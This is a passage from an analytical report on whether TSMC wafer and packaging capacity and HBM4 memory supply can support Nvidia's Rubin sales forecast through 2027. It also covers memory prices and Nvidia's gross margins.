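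If TSMC's capacity instead grows steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during 2027, the average is 165,000. That raises the result to about nine million packages and $460 billion, not counting any work by Amkor or SPIL. On these rough numbers, Nvidia can reach its forecast if TSMC's expansion stays close to schedule, or if Rubin earns more per package than Blackwell did.

### Whether packaging was still the tightest step in late 2026

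In July 2026 packaging may well have been tighter than wafers. When two analysts on TSMC's call asked whether Intel's packaging was a threat, Wei welcomed Intel's packaging, saying it would let customers package more of the wafers they buy from TSMC and so help TSMC's main business. His answer is stronger evidence than a general complaint about shortages, because a foundry gains from a rival's packaging only if it can make more wafers than it can package.

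The packaging shortage seems to have eased over the following months. In the estimate that TrendForce relayed, the gap between packaging supply and demand would shrink from about 20 percent in June to 10 percent by the end of the year, with further improvement in 2027. In September, Chen reported that CoWoS was still short, but so were TSMC's 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer processes. The possible 20 percent price increase described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* also suggests that customers had few alternatives.

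TSMC can add packaging faster than it can add wafers. The equipment arrives in less than a year and can go in an old display factory, while new chipmaking lines have to wait for cleanroom space. TSMC plans its packaging around its wafer output. iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* reports that after Huang visited Taiwan to secure capacity for Rubin, TSMC decided to make 20,000 more 3-nanometer wafers a month. Morgan Stanley then raised its estimate of CoWoS capacity from 100,000 to at least 120,000 wafers a month.

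Packaging was therefore still in short supply in late 2026, but it was probably no longer the main constraint on Rubin, which also needs scarce 3-nanometer wafers and HBM4. Packaging may have remained the main constraint for longer on Blackwell, whose dies come from an older process.

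## Wafer capacity at TSMC in 2026

TSMC makes Blackwell's GPU dies on its 5-nanometer family of processes and Rubin's on its 3-nanometer family. NVIDIA's November announcement lists both families for Vera Rubin but doesn't specify which parts use which, so some of the smaller dies or the switch chips may still come from 5-nanometer lines. Many other companies also want the 3-nanometer wafers that Rubin's main dies need.

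### Who else wants 3-nanometer wafers

By the time Blackwell went on sale in late 2024, the makers of expensive phones had mostly moved on from 5-nanometer chips. The 3-nanometer lines are more crowded. Wei listed their users on 16 April in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) as phones, AI and other high-performance computing, cars and connected devices. He included the base dies at the bottom of HBM stacks, so some of the memory beside a GPU also takes 3-nanometer wafers.

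The large cloud companies design their own chips, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, and compete with Nvidia for the same wafers. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* notes that TSMC makes the chips whether a cloud company designs its own or buys from Nvidia or AMD. A company that replaces Nvidia GPUs with its own chips may therefore take wafers that Nvidia could have used.

Server CPUs are another growing use of TSMC's wafers, because AI agents run a lot of ordinary software. The Vera CPUs that Nvidia sells separately don't count toward the $1 trillion, but they probably use 3-nanometer wafers that could otherwise go to products that do.

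TSMC's quarterly results show how much of its business has shifted to AI. TSMC reports AI chips under "high-performance computing," a category that also includes PC and server processors and networking chips.

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.7bn | $35.9bn | $40.2bn | $46.7bn |
| High-performance computing, share of revenue | 55% | 61% | 66% | 68% |
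| Phones, share of revenue | 32% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| 3-nanometer, share of wafer revenue | 28% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 5-nanometer, share of wafer revenue | 35% | 36% | 33% | 28% |

TSMC's quarterly revenue from high-performance computing grew from about $18.5 billion to $31.8 billion, while its revenue from phones fell from $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion. AI accounts for nearly all of the growth, but it has not displaced phone makers. Some of the decline in phone revenue has other causes, such as expensive memory, which has hurt sales of cheaper models. The newest phone chips are moving to TSMC's 2-nanometer process, which should free some 3-nanometer wafers.

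### What TSMC said about the shortage

TSMC became more worried about supply, and more willing to spend, as the year went on.

| Call | Forecast for 2026 revenue growth | 2026 capital budget | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | close to 30% | $52–56bn | TSMC's wafers are the bottleneck |
| 16 April | above 30% | high end of $52–56bn | very tight, and likely to stay so |
| 16 July | slightly above 40% | $60–64bn | "very big" gap; packaging limits customers' growth |
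| 15 October | about 44% | $60–64bn | gap still large; 2027 tighter than 2026 |

On TSMC's January call, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked whether a lack of electricity for data centers would hold AI back. Wei said he had asked the cloud companies the same question. They told him they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Their answer is useful evidence, but companies that want more chips have little reason to tell their supplier that they lack the power to run them.

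In July, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said that he and other analysts assumed demand for 3-nanometer and newer chips was 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei, who never put a number on the gap, said only that it was very big.

Reports of TSMC's October call differ slightly on the outlook. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reported that TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported that Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because TSMC was expanding while customers kept raising their requests. TSMC said it did not expect to catch up with demand in 2027, even after allowing for its customers' finances and the power available to them.

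Wei didn't rank wafers and packaging consistently across TSMC's calls. He named wafers as the constraint in January, called both very tight in April and pointed to packaging in July. By the end of the year, wafers were probably the tighter of the two for Rubin. Martin (2026) reported in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that memory was the biggest constraint Nvidia cited on its August call, although Huang also said that its entire supply chain was "running flat out".

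### Wafers for a million Rubin GPUs

A Rubin GPU has two large dies, so a million GPUs need two million good ones. The number of wafers is

W = 2,000,000 / (N × y)

where N is the number of whole dies on a wafer and y is the yield. With the earlier example's dies of 800 square millimeters (64 to a wafer) and its 70 percent yield,

W = 2,000,000 / (64 × 0.70) ≈ 45,000 wafers

Neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes the yield, so the 70 percent is only an assumption. It makes a large difference:

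| Yield | GPUs per wafer | Wafers per million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 19.2 | 52,000 |
| 70% | 22.4 | 45,000 |
| 80% | 25.6 | 39,000 |
| 90% | 28.8 | 35,000 |

Rubin's dies are closer to 850 square millimeters, which reduces N to about 60 and raises the wafer count at 70 percent yield to 48,000. The count also excludes the small connection dies, the Vera CPUs and the switch chips. But the spare circuits on each die may well raise the usable yield above 70 percent.

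Estimated packaging capacity in 2027 is enough for about nine million GPUs. If all of them were Rubin, Nvidia would need about 400,000 GPU wafers that year, or 33,500 a month. After Huang's visit, TSMC reportedly agreed to make 20,000 more 3-nanometer wafers a month. If Nvidia got them all, they would be enough for 5.4 million GPUs a year, or 60 percent of the nine million.

### Why a new fab takes years

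To build a fab, or chip factory, TSMC has to get land and permits, then put up a building with a cleanroom and very large supplies of power and water. Next it installs the machines, including lithography scanners that only ASML of the Netherlands can make. Engineers then run test wafers and adjust hundreds of steps until enough of the chips work. Customers also have to qualify the new site, which means checking that its chips perform like those from the old one.

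Wei said in April that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by January 2026, but plans to begin volume production there only in the third quarter of 2027.

For the money it was about to spend in 2026, Wei expected almost no extra output that year and only a little in 2027. He was looking to 2028 and 2029 for a real increase. The 3-nanometer schedule that 张 reported in October is consistent with this:

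| New 3-nanometer fab | Start of volume production | Help toward sales by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | Some, while output is still rising |
| Second Arizona fab | Third quarter of 2027 | Almost none |
| Tainan, an additional fab announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 | None |
| Second Japan fab | 2028 | None |

A wafer must be started by about late July 2027 for its GPU to be sold that year, and the last column is based on that deadline. Only the first Tainan fab opens early enough to matter, and it may have only a few weeks or months of early production before then. Nearly all the Rubin dies that count toward the $1 trillion must therefore come from fabs that were already running in 2026.

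### What TSMC can do sooner

TSMC's fastest way to add a large amount of 3-nanometer capacity is to convert 5-nanometer lines, because the two processes use many of the same machines. It is already converting some 5-nanometer equipment in Tainan. It also moves individual production steps to fabs with spare machines. However, Blackwell's dies are made on the 5-nanometer family, so converting lines too early would reduce Blackwell output to increase Rubin output.

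TSMC can also get more wafers from the machines it has. Wei said in January that using AI in its own fabs could improve productivity by 1 or 2 percent, a gain he described as free. In April TSMC said it would wind down two old fabs that process smaller wafers and use the space for its leading-edge business.

Improving yield can help more than any of these if yield starts out low. Going from 70 to 80 percent in the example gives 14 percent more GPUs from the same wafers, without new machines or waiting for a building.

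These measures seem to be working. If wafers are a constant share of TSMC's revenue, its 3-nanometer sales grew by about 60 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, before any of the new fabs had opened. Sales of 5-nanometer wafers rose by only about 10 percent. Higher prices may explain part of the 3-nanometer growth, so the number of wafers probably rose by less than 60 percent. TSMC also can't keep this up indefinitely, since it can convert each machine only once.

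### Spending and wafer prices

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on plants and equipment in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. Its 2026 budget is more than twice the 2024 figure, and 70 to 80 percent of that budget is for advanced chipmaking processes. Some of the increase is only inflation, which Wei cited in July as the second reason for raising the budget, after demand.

By the end of September 2026, TSMC had spent $40.6 billion of the budget. To reach the low end of its range, it would have to spend at least $19 billion in the last three months of the year, well above the $15.7 billion that was the most it had spent in any earlier quarter that year. It may fall short if machines arrive late. TSMC gave no figure for 2027, but 张 cites forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, against an average of $75 billion among analysts surveyed by Bloomberg. Most of that money would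 add output after the period the $1 trillion forecast covers.

TSMC has been much more restrained on prices than the memory makers. On the January call, Brett Simpson of Arete Research estimated that its average wafer price had risen about 20 percent in each of the past two years. Part of the increase came from customers moving to newer, more expensive processes. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, replied that the company's pricing was "strategic, not opportunistic" and that the gains from it had been just enough to cover the rising cost of tools, materials and labor.

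When an analyst asked in July whether a leading foundry should earn more than a memory company, Wei joked that he was jealous of one memory maker's 86 percent gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs), but said TSMC's customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase. TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.9 percent in 2025 to 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That is far more than an inflation adjustment would produce, though full fabs and better productivity also raise the margin. It fell to 66.4 percent in the third quarter, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to larger shipments of 2-nanometer chips, which are still expensive to make.

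The restraint may not last. Supply-chain sources told Chen that the most important message of the October call was how openly TSMC now asserts its bargaining power (*TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, 2026).

Nvidia could afford to pay much more for wafers. If a 3-nanometer wafer costs $25,000, an illustrative figure, and yields 22.4 GPUs, the two main dies cost about $1,100 per GPU, against estimated revenue of around $50,000. In an auction, Nvidia could outbid almost any phone maker. But TSMC allocates wafers by negotiating with its customers, years ahead where it can, and said in April that it does not "play favorites". This protects smaller customers, but it also means that Nvidia can't resolve a wafer shortage just by paying more.

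### Whether TSMC has been too cautious

Analysts pressed TSMC on its wafer capacity at every call from January to July. Simpson said TSMC's AI customers had been short of supply since 2024. Others warned that a long shortage would drive customers to Samsung and Intel, and Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that tight capacity was the main reason some had already left. Tesla had signed a deal with Samsung, and has since started a chip factory project, Terafab, with SpaceX.

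The critics can also point out that TSMC's record capital budget for 2026 is hardly larger relative to revenue than the year before. Capital spending was 34 percent of revenue in 2025 and will be 34 to 36 percent in 2026 if TSMC meets its October forecast. In April the chief financial officer said he expected revenue to keep growing faster than spending. A company that saw a very large gap between supply and demand and wanted to close it quickly could raise spending faster than revenue.

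Wei's main defense is that TSMC bears the cost if demand falls short. TSMC has to find customers from 2028 onward for a fab it approves in 2026, and it has already spent most of the fab's cost by the time it opens. When Hariharan asked in January about fears of an AI bubble, Wei said he was "also very nervous about it" and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". If TSMC builds too little, its customers bear much of the loss because they have to wait for chips. TSMC therefore has a reason to build less than its customers would like, even if its forecasts are no worse than theirs.

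He also distrusts the sum of his customers' forecasts. In July he said he believed each of them, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." For example, if three chip designers each expect to win half of a market for 10 million chips, together they will ask TSMC for 15 million. TSMC checks customers' requests against the progress of data centers, down to the buildings and racks, and by October it was sending its own teams to inspect sites in the United States.

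Chip buyers ordered too much during the Covid shortage, then cut back sharply once their warehouses were full. In *TSMC to Elon Musk*, the industry commentator Nenni (2026) calls that period a painful supply-chain lesson and regards TSMC's forecast as the most trusted in the business.

In hindsight, TSMC planned too little 3-nanometer capacity. It normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches the planned size, but in April 2026 it made an exception for 3-nanometer. It then added another fab in October and raised its revenue forecast on three calls in a row. But to help Nvidia much in 2027, TSMC would have had to commit to new fabs in 2024 or early 2025, when the size of demand was far less clear.

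Spending more in 2026 might not have sped up TSMC's expansion much. In July TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but by October it described the supply of chipmaking equipment as tight. The argument over TSMC's caution in expanding now mostly concerns 2028 and later. The number of fabs available for the $1 trillion forecast is already settled, but the number of good wafers they produce, and how many of those Nvidia gets, can still change.

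### How far the supply depends on Taiwan

TSMC makes its 3-nanometer wafers in Taiwan until its second Arizona fab starts up. The first Arizona fab has been in volume production since late 2024, but it uses a process from the 5-nanometer family, so it can make dies for Blackwell but not Rubin's main dies. Almost every Rubin GPU sold by the end of 2027 will therefore contain dies made in Taiwan, mostly in Tainan. Most of the packaging is also done in Taiwan, so a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop production at any of several steps.

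TSMC's overseas expansion will shift advanced production away from Taiwan slowly. The company has now committed $265 billion to Arizona and says about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips will eventually be there, but it has given no firm date. Over the next several years, it plans 13 advanced chipmaking and packaging fabs in Taiwan and five or six plants overseas. TSMC prefers to start each new process in Taiwan, close to the engineers who developed it, so the newest chips will keep coming from there first.

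Electricity is a more ordinary risk. Asked in January about power for data centers, Wei said his first worry was whether Taiwan would have enough for TSMC's own expansion. The island imports nearly all its fuel. In April, with conflict in the Middle East threatening shipments, TSMC reported that the government had secured liquefied natural gas through at least May. That guaranteed supply for about six weeks, roughly half the time it takes to make a wafer. TSMC also held safety stocks of helium and other gases and expected no near-term disruption. Its revenue rose in each of the next two quarters, so any effect on output was too small to show in revenue.

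## High-bandwidth memory and the price rises of 2026

The memory in Nvidia's GPUs comes from SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. These companies also make most of the ordinary DRAM in phones, PCs and servers, so GPUs compete with those devices for the same factories. In 2026 memory of every kind became far more expensive, and in August Nvidia told investors to expect lower profit margins as a result.

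### How memory makers build a stack

An HBM stack starts as DRAM dies on a wafer, much like ordinary memory. The memory maker etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form vertical wires. It grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimeter, cuts it into dies, then stacks and bonds 12 of them. A base die at the bottom passes data between the memory and the GPU. The HBM4 stack of 13 dies is about 0.775 millimeters tall, no thicker than a single wafer before grinding.

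HBM takes more wafer area than ordinary memory to store the same number of bits. The copper wires and the circuits for a very wide connection use up space on each die. Stacking also wastes good dies. If each of the 12 dies has a 99 percent chance of bonding correctly, the chance that the whole stack works is

0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

so 11 percent of stacks fail, even though most of the dies in them were good. At 98 percent per die, 22 percent fail. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E needed about three times as much wafer supply as ordinary DDR5 memory for the same number of bits, and it expected a higher ratio for HBM4.

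A GPU therefore uses far more memory silicon than computing silicon. If an HBM4 die measures 130 square millimeters, about 485 fit on a wafer. If 70 percent of those end up in working stacks, each wafer supplies about 340 dies, enough for three and a half Rubin GPUs. A million GPUs would then need about 280,000 memory wafers, six times the 45,000 needed for their main computing dies.

### What HBM4 changes

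HBM4 doubles the number of data connections per stack. The speed of each connection follows from the bandwidth Nvidia gives for the whole GPU:

speed per connection = 8 × bandwidth / (stacks × connections per stack)

The 8 converts bytes to bits.

| | Connections per stack | Speed per connection | Bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, HBM3E | 1,024 | 7.8 gigabits/s | 8 terabytes/s |
| Rubin, June 2026 datasheet | 2,048 | 10.7 gigabits/s | 22 terabytes/s |
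| Rubin, current product page | 2,048 | 9.4 gigabits/s | 19.2 terabytes/s |

Most of the improvement comes from the wider connection. Even after reducing its specification, Nvidia still needs memory 17 percent faster than the HBM4 industry standard of 8 gigabits per second. More stacks should pass their tests at the lower speed.

Memory makers used to build the base die on their own DRAM process. For HBM4, SK hynix turned to TSMC, and Samsung uses a 4-nanometer process at its own foundry, because these processes make faster and more efficient logic circuits. SK hynix reportedly uses an older TSMC process for its HBM4 base dies. If so, the 3-nanometer base dies that Wei mentioned in April are probably for later memory and don't compete with Rubin for wafers.

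### The memory in one rack

A Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs with eight stacks each. Dividing Nvidia's 288 gigabytes per GPU by eight gives 36 gigabytes per stack, so the rack contains

72 × 8 = 576 stacks

576 × 36 GB = 20,736 GB ≈ 20.7 terabytes

or 6,912 memory dies, not counting the base dies.

The rack also needs ordinary memory for its CPUs. When Nvidia presented the system in January 2026, each Vera CPU had up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power type of DRAM that phones also use. With 36 CPUs, the rack has up to 54 terabytes of it, more than two and a half times the amount of HBM. At Micron's ratio of three to one, the 20.7 terabytes of HBM takes as much wafer area as 62 terabytes of ordinary memory. The CPUs' memory therefore uses nearly as much of the memory makers' capacity as the HBM does. The servers also need flash storage, which memory makers call NAND and which keeps data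 when the power is off.

### Three suppliers for Rubin

SK hynix sold more than half of the world's HBM in 2025, but Samsung seems to have started volume sales for Rubin first. Samsung said in its first-quarter results that it had begun volume sales of HBM4 for Vera Rubin, along with memory modules for the CPUs (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). SK hynix reportedly began volume shipments of 12-layer HBM4 to Nvidia only at the end of June (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*).

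Epoch AI estimates that packaging and testing take eight weeks. At that pace, memory that left SK hynix at the end of June would have reached finished GPUs in late August. Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin in early August, so the first racks probably used Samsung's memory or smaller, earlier batches from SK hynix.

Micron said in December 2025 that its HBM4 ran at more than 11 gigabits per second and would reach high volume in the second quarter of 2026. In August Kress said Nvidia was working with all three suppliers to increase capacity. Nvidia doesn't publish how it divides its orders, but SK hynix probably has the largest share, given its lead in earlier generations and its agreements with Nvidia.

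Nvidia and SK hynix signed a multi-year agreement on memory supply and development in June (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement*). In July, Nvidia and SK hynix's parent, SK Group, announced a partnership worth more than $500 billion. It includes long-term HBM4 supply for Vera Rubin and a two-gigawatt data center in South Korea, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Secures SK Hynix HBM Memory In $500B AI Infrastructure Deal*. Chen (2026) reports in *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM* that the companies signed letters of intent, so the $500 billion figure is not a firm order for memory.

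Even before these agreements, memory makers were selling their output well in advance. SK hynix said in October 2025 that customers had claimed all of its DRAM and NAND production for 2026. By December, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply. The practice has since spread to more of the market. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reported in September that memory makers were still signing long-term agreements and that the imbalance between supply and demand would worsen in 2027.

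New plants will add little memory supply before the end of the period the $1 trillion forecast covers. In late 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to start production in a new building at Pyeongtaek in 2028. SK hynix was further ahead and had begun installing equipment at a new fab in Cheongju in October 2025.

HBM has to reach TSMC by early November 2027 to go into a GPU sold that year. If the DRAM wafer takes three months and stacking and testing take at least one more, the memory maker must start the wafer by about the beginning of July. The Idaho fab would open too late to help much, so most of the additional HBM for 2027 has to come from Cheongju and from older lines that the three companies convert from other memory.

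### Prices through 2026 and the forecast for 2027

Large buyers of DRAM usually pay contract prices, which they negotiate with the memory makers each quarter. These prices rose fastest in the first half of 2026.

| Quarter | Change in DRAM contract prices from the quarter before |
|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | about 80% |
| Q3 2026 | about 40% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15%, or about 20% |
| Q1 2027, forecast | 5–10% |
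| Q2 2027, forecast | 3–8% |
| Q3 2027, forecast | 0–5% |
| Q4 2027, forecast | 0–5% |

The 2026 figures come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), except the range of 10 to 15 percent, which is TrendForce's own forecast. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the forecasts for 2027. With the 2026 increases combined, a buyer paid nearly three times as much in the fourth quarter as in the first.

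Even with slower increases, TrendForce's forecasts imply a higher average price in 2027 than in 2026. If the first-quarter 2026 price is 100, the midpoints of the forecasts give an average of about 204 for 2026 and about 323 for 2027, 59 percent higher. The average rises this much because buyers will pay the high prices for all of 2027, after paying them for only part of 2026.

The shortage also affected products unrelated to AI. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) summarizes TrendForce's October research, which found that phone production was shrinking as memory costs rose, while memory makers moved capacity from phones and PCs to servers. The makers still could not supply the mix of server memory that customers wanted, partly because packaging and testing capacity was short. Customers whose long-term contracts kept prices within an agreed range paid less than the market rate.

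Smaller buyers were worse off. Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) reports that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two to three quarters. This probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts, since TrendForce expects total production to grow in 2027.

Prices of NAND, the flash memory used for storage, were still rising by 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026, but TrendForce expects production to exceed demand in 2027. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) gives a forecast of flat prices or a fall of up to 5 percent in the first quarter, with further falls from the second quarter. A rack's storage should therefore get cheaper while its memory gets more expensive.

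HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for wafers, so their prices are connected, though they don't move in step. If a wafer holds three times as many bits of ordinary memory as of HBM, HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes. At that ratio, ordinary memory would bring in the same revenue per wafer at $1 to $1.83 per gigabit. When the price of ordinary memory triples, a memory maker can demand much more for HBM because it could use the wafers for ordinary memory instead.

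At TrendForce's prices, a 36-gigabyte (288-gigabit) stack would cost between $864 and $1,584. The HBM would cost $6,900 to $12,700 for one Rubin GPU and roughly $500,000 to $900,000 for a rack. By the earlier illustrative estimate, the two main computing dies in each GPU cost only about $1,100 together.

### What memory does to Nvidia's margins

In November 2025, Kress said that input costs were rising but that Nvidia was working to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). She gave up that target on 26 August 2026. On the August earnings call, she described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said that price increases had exceeded Nvidia's expectations and would continue into 2027 (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026).

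| Period | Gross margin forecast in August | Result or latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2026 | | 75.0% (result) |
| August–October 2026 | 74%, plus or minus half a point | 74.8% (result) |
| November 2026–January 2027 | 71–72% | 71–72% |
| Fiscal 2028 | 72–73% | 72–73% |

Nvidia beat its third-quarter forecast, which Kress credited on the November call to a favorable mix of products. Cheaper memory was not the reason, and she kept the fourth-quarter forecast low. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reprints the company's outlook, which forecast $130 billion of revenue for the fourth quarter. At a margin of 71.5 percent, Nvidia would have $93 billion left after production costs, compared with $72 billion in the second quarter. The fourth quarter's extra week explains only a small part of the increase. Expensive memory is reducing Nvidia's profit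 on each dollar of sales, but total profit keeps growing.

Kress said that price increases taking effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028 would help margins recover. An example shows why they might recover only partly. Nvidia puts its revenue from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin at about $40 billion, including networking and other equipment. At its figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts, that is about $100,000 per GPU. Suppose that each GPU first costs $25,000 to make, and that memory then adds $3,500:

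| | Revenue per GPU | Cost per GPU | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $100,000 | $25,000 | 75.0% |
| Nvidia absorbs the increase | $100,000 | $28,500 | 71.5% |
| Nvidia passes on the exact amount | $103,500 | $28,500 | 72.5% |

The last two margins are the midpoints of Nvidia's forecasts for the fourth quarter and fiscal 2028. The margins are consistent with Nvidia passing on its additional costs without its usual markup, though other combinations of cost and price would give the same margins. If memory costs rise further in 2027, as Kress expects, Nvidia will have to raise prices by more than $3,500 per GPU to reach the same result. Part of its revenue growth would then come from higher prices rather than more hardware.

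Memory prices can easily explain an increase of $3,500. One Rubin GPU has 2,304 gigabits of HBM, so a rise of $1.50 per gigabit would account for nearly all of it. There are another 6,000 gigabits of CPU memory per GPU, so an increase of 10 cents per gigabit adds $600, whether Nvidia or another company in the supply chain buys the memory.

Memory may not explain the whole fall. Nvidia's gross margin dropped from 75 percent to about 71 percent when Blackwell production was starting, excluding a large charge for chips it could no longer sell to China. New products often have low yields at first, and Vera Rubin makes up a growing share of sales in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027. The fiscal 2028 forecast is better evidence of a lasting memory cost, because Rubin production should have stabilized by then.

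### Whether memory limits the number of GPUs

The transcript does not fully support Martin's report that memory was the biggest constraint Nvidia cited in August. Kress discussed memory mainly as a cost, but said Nvidia and its suppliers were trying to increase capacity. James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang to rank the constraints, giving power, DRAM and wafers as examples, but Huang declined to do so.

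At TrendForce's prices, HBM stacks cost Nvidia 7 to 13 percent of the revenue from a Rubin GPU, so it could still build GPUs at a large profit if the stacks doubled in price. Paying more would not get Nvidia more stacks immediately, however, because memory makers need equipment for drilling, thinning, stacking and testing as well as DRAM wafers.

Nvidia's technical choices suggest that the quantity of HBM4 matters too. Besides accepting slower memory, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix in August to supply a larger share of stacks with eight layers instead of 12. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) gives heat, packaging yields and memory availability as reasons.

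Shorter stacks use fewer dies and are easier to make. At 99 percent success per die, 92 percent of eight-layer stacks would work, against 89 percent with 12 layers. The supply of dies would also go further:

| Share of eight-layer stacks | Average dies per stack | Additional stacks from the same dies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | |
| One-third | 10.7 | 12.5% |
| All | 8 | 50% |

A GPU with eight shorter stacks would have 192 gigabytes of memory instead of 288, if the dies have the same capacity. Its bandwidth could stay the same, because the number of connections doesn't depend on the number of layers. If memory dies are scarce, Nvidia can therefore ship GPUs with less memory, at least to customers whose AI models fit. This makes memory a less rigid limit than the computing dies, since a Rubin GPU can't ship without both of its computing dies.

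Shipments in late 2026 also suggest that memory wasn't severely limiting Nvidia. 박 reported on 2 December that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, which takes at least 576,000 HBM4 stacks. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from about 70 percent to about 75 percent, Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned on 12 November, also said that Nvidia's supply agreements ran to the end of the decade.

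But Nvidia may need far more than 1,000 racks a month in 2027. The nine million GPUs that TSMC's packaging could support would take 72 million stacks a year, or six million a month. If all those GPUs were Rubin, the memory makers would have to supply about ten times as many HBM4 stacks as the December shipments required. They can switch lines from Blackwell's HBM3E to HBM4, so total HBM production doesn't have to grow tenfold. Still, it is too early to conclude that they can supply enough HBM4 for a full year of Rubin production.

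In 2026, memory therefore mostly affected the cost and specifications of Nvidia's GPUs. It could limit how many GPUs Nvidia can supply in 2027, particularly if HBM4 yields are lower than expected or memory makers earn more from ordinary DRAM. The supply of 3-nanometer wafers still looks like the harder limit, because Nvidia has no fallback for its computing dies equivalent to the eight-layer memory stack.

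### Whether scarce memory is a good sign for Nvidia

Kress told investors that the AI buildout was causing much of the memory shortage, which made tight supply "a symptom of the same demand surge that's driving our own growth". She argued that this cost increase, unlike an ordinary one, came with an offsetting benefit.

Phone production was falling in late 2026, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) described consumer electronics makers struggling to absorb higher costs. Weak demand from these customers would normally make memory cheaper, but prices rose because memory makers could sell so much to AI data centers.

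Supply also affects memory prices. Memory makers chose to shift production and restrict shipments to some customers, and they can't quickly add capacity because new factories take two or three years to build. TrendForce forecasts that NAND prices will fall in 2027 because it expects production to grow quickly while total demand declines. When memory production is slow to expand, high prices can therefore make AI demand look stronger than it is.

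The claim of an offsetting benefit is weaker. Nvidia benefits from the demand for AI, but it would benefit more if memory were plentiful and cheap. Memory makers are also competing with Nvidia for its customers' money. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and NAND would take up 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It expected total spending to rise by 50 percent in 2027. Spending on everything else would then change by a factor of

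(1 − 0.68) × 1.5 / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.91

If memory takes 68 percent of the cloud companies' budgets in 2027, as TrendForce estimated, they would spend 9 percent less that year on processors, networking, buildings and power. That is very hard to reconcile with Nvidia's forecast of 75 percent growth, even though Nvidia's revenue includes the memory inside its systems and about half of its data-center sales go to customers other than the cloud companies. TrendForce's estimate was probably too high, since in November it cut its forecasts for 2027 memory revenue to $1.15 trillion for DRAM and $419 billion for NAND. But even if memory takes only half of the cloud companies' budgets, it will use a lot of money that could go to GPUs.

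凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026), which covered the November forecast, also reported that some cloud companies had begun to reduce their orders for server memory and storage in the fourth quarter of 2026. TrendForce expected other cloud companies to take the DRAM quickly, so supply would stay tight. But if Kress is right that memory prices follow AI demand, a sharp fall in DRAM prices without a large increase in production would probably be accompanied by weaker orders for Nvidia's GPUs, even if cheaper memory improved its margins for a while.

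## Nvidia's advance purchases and payments to suppliers, May to November 2026

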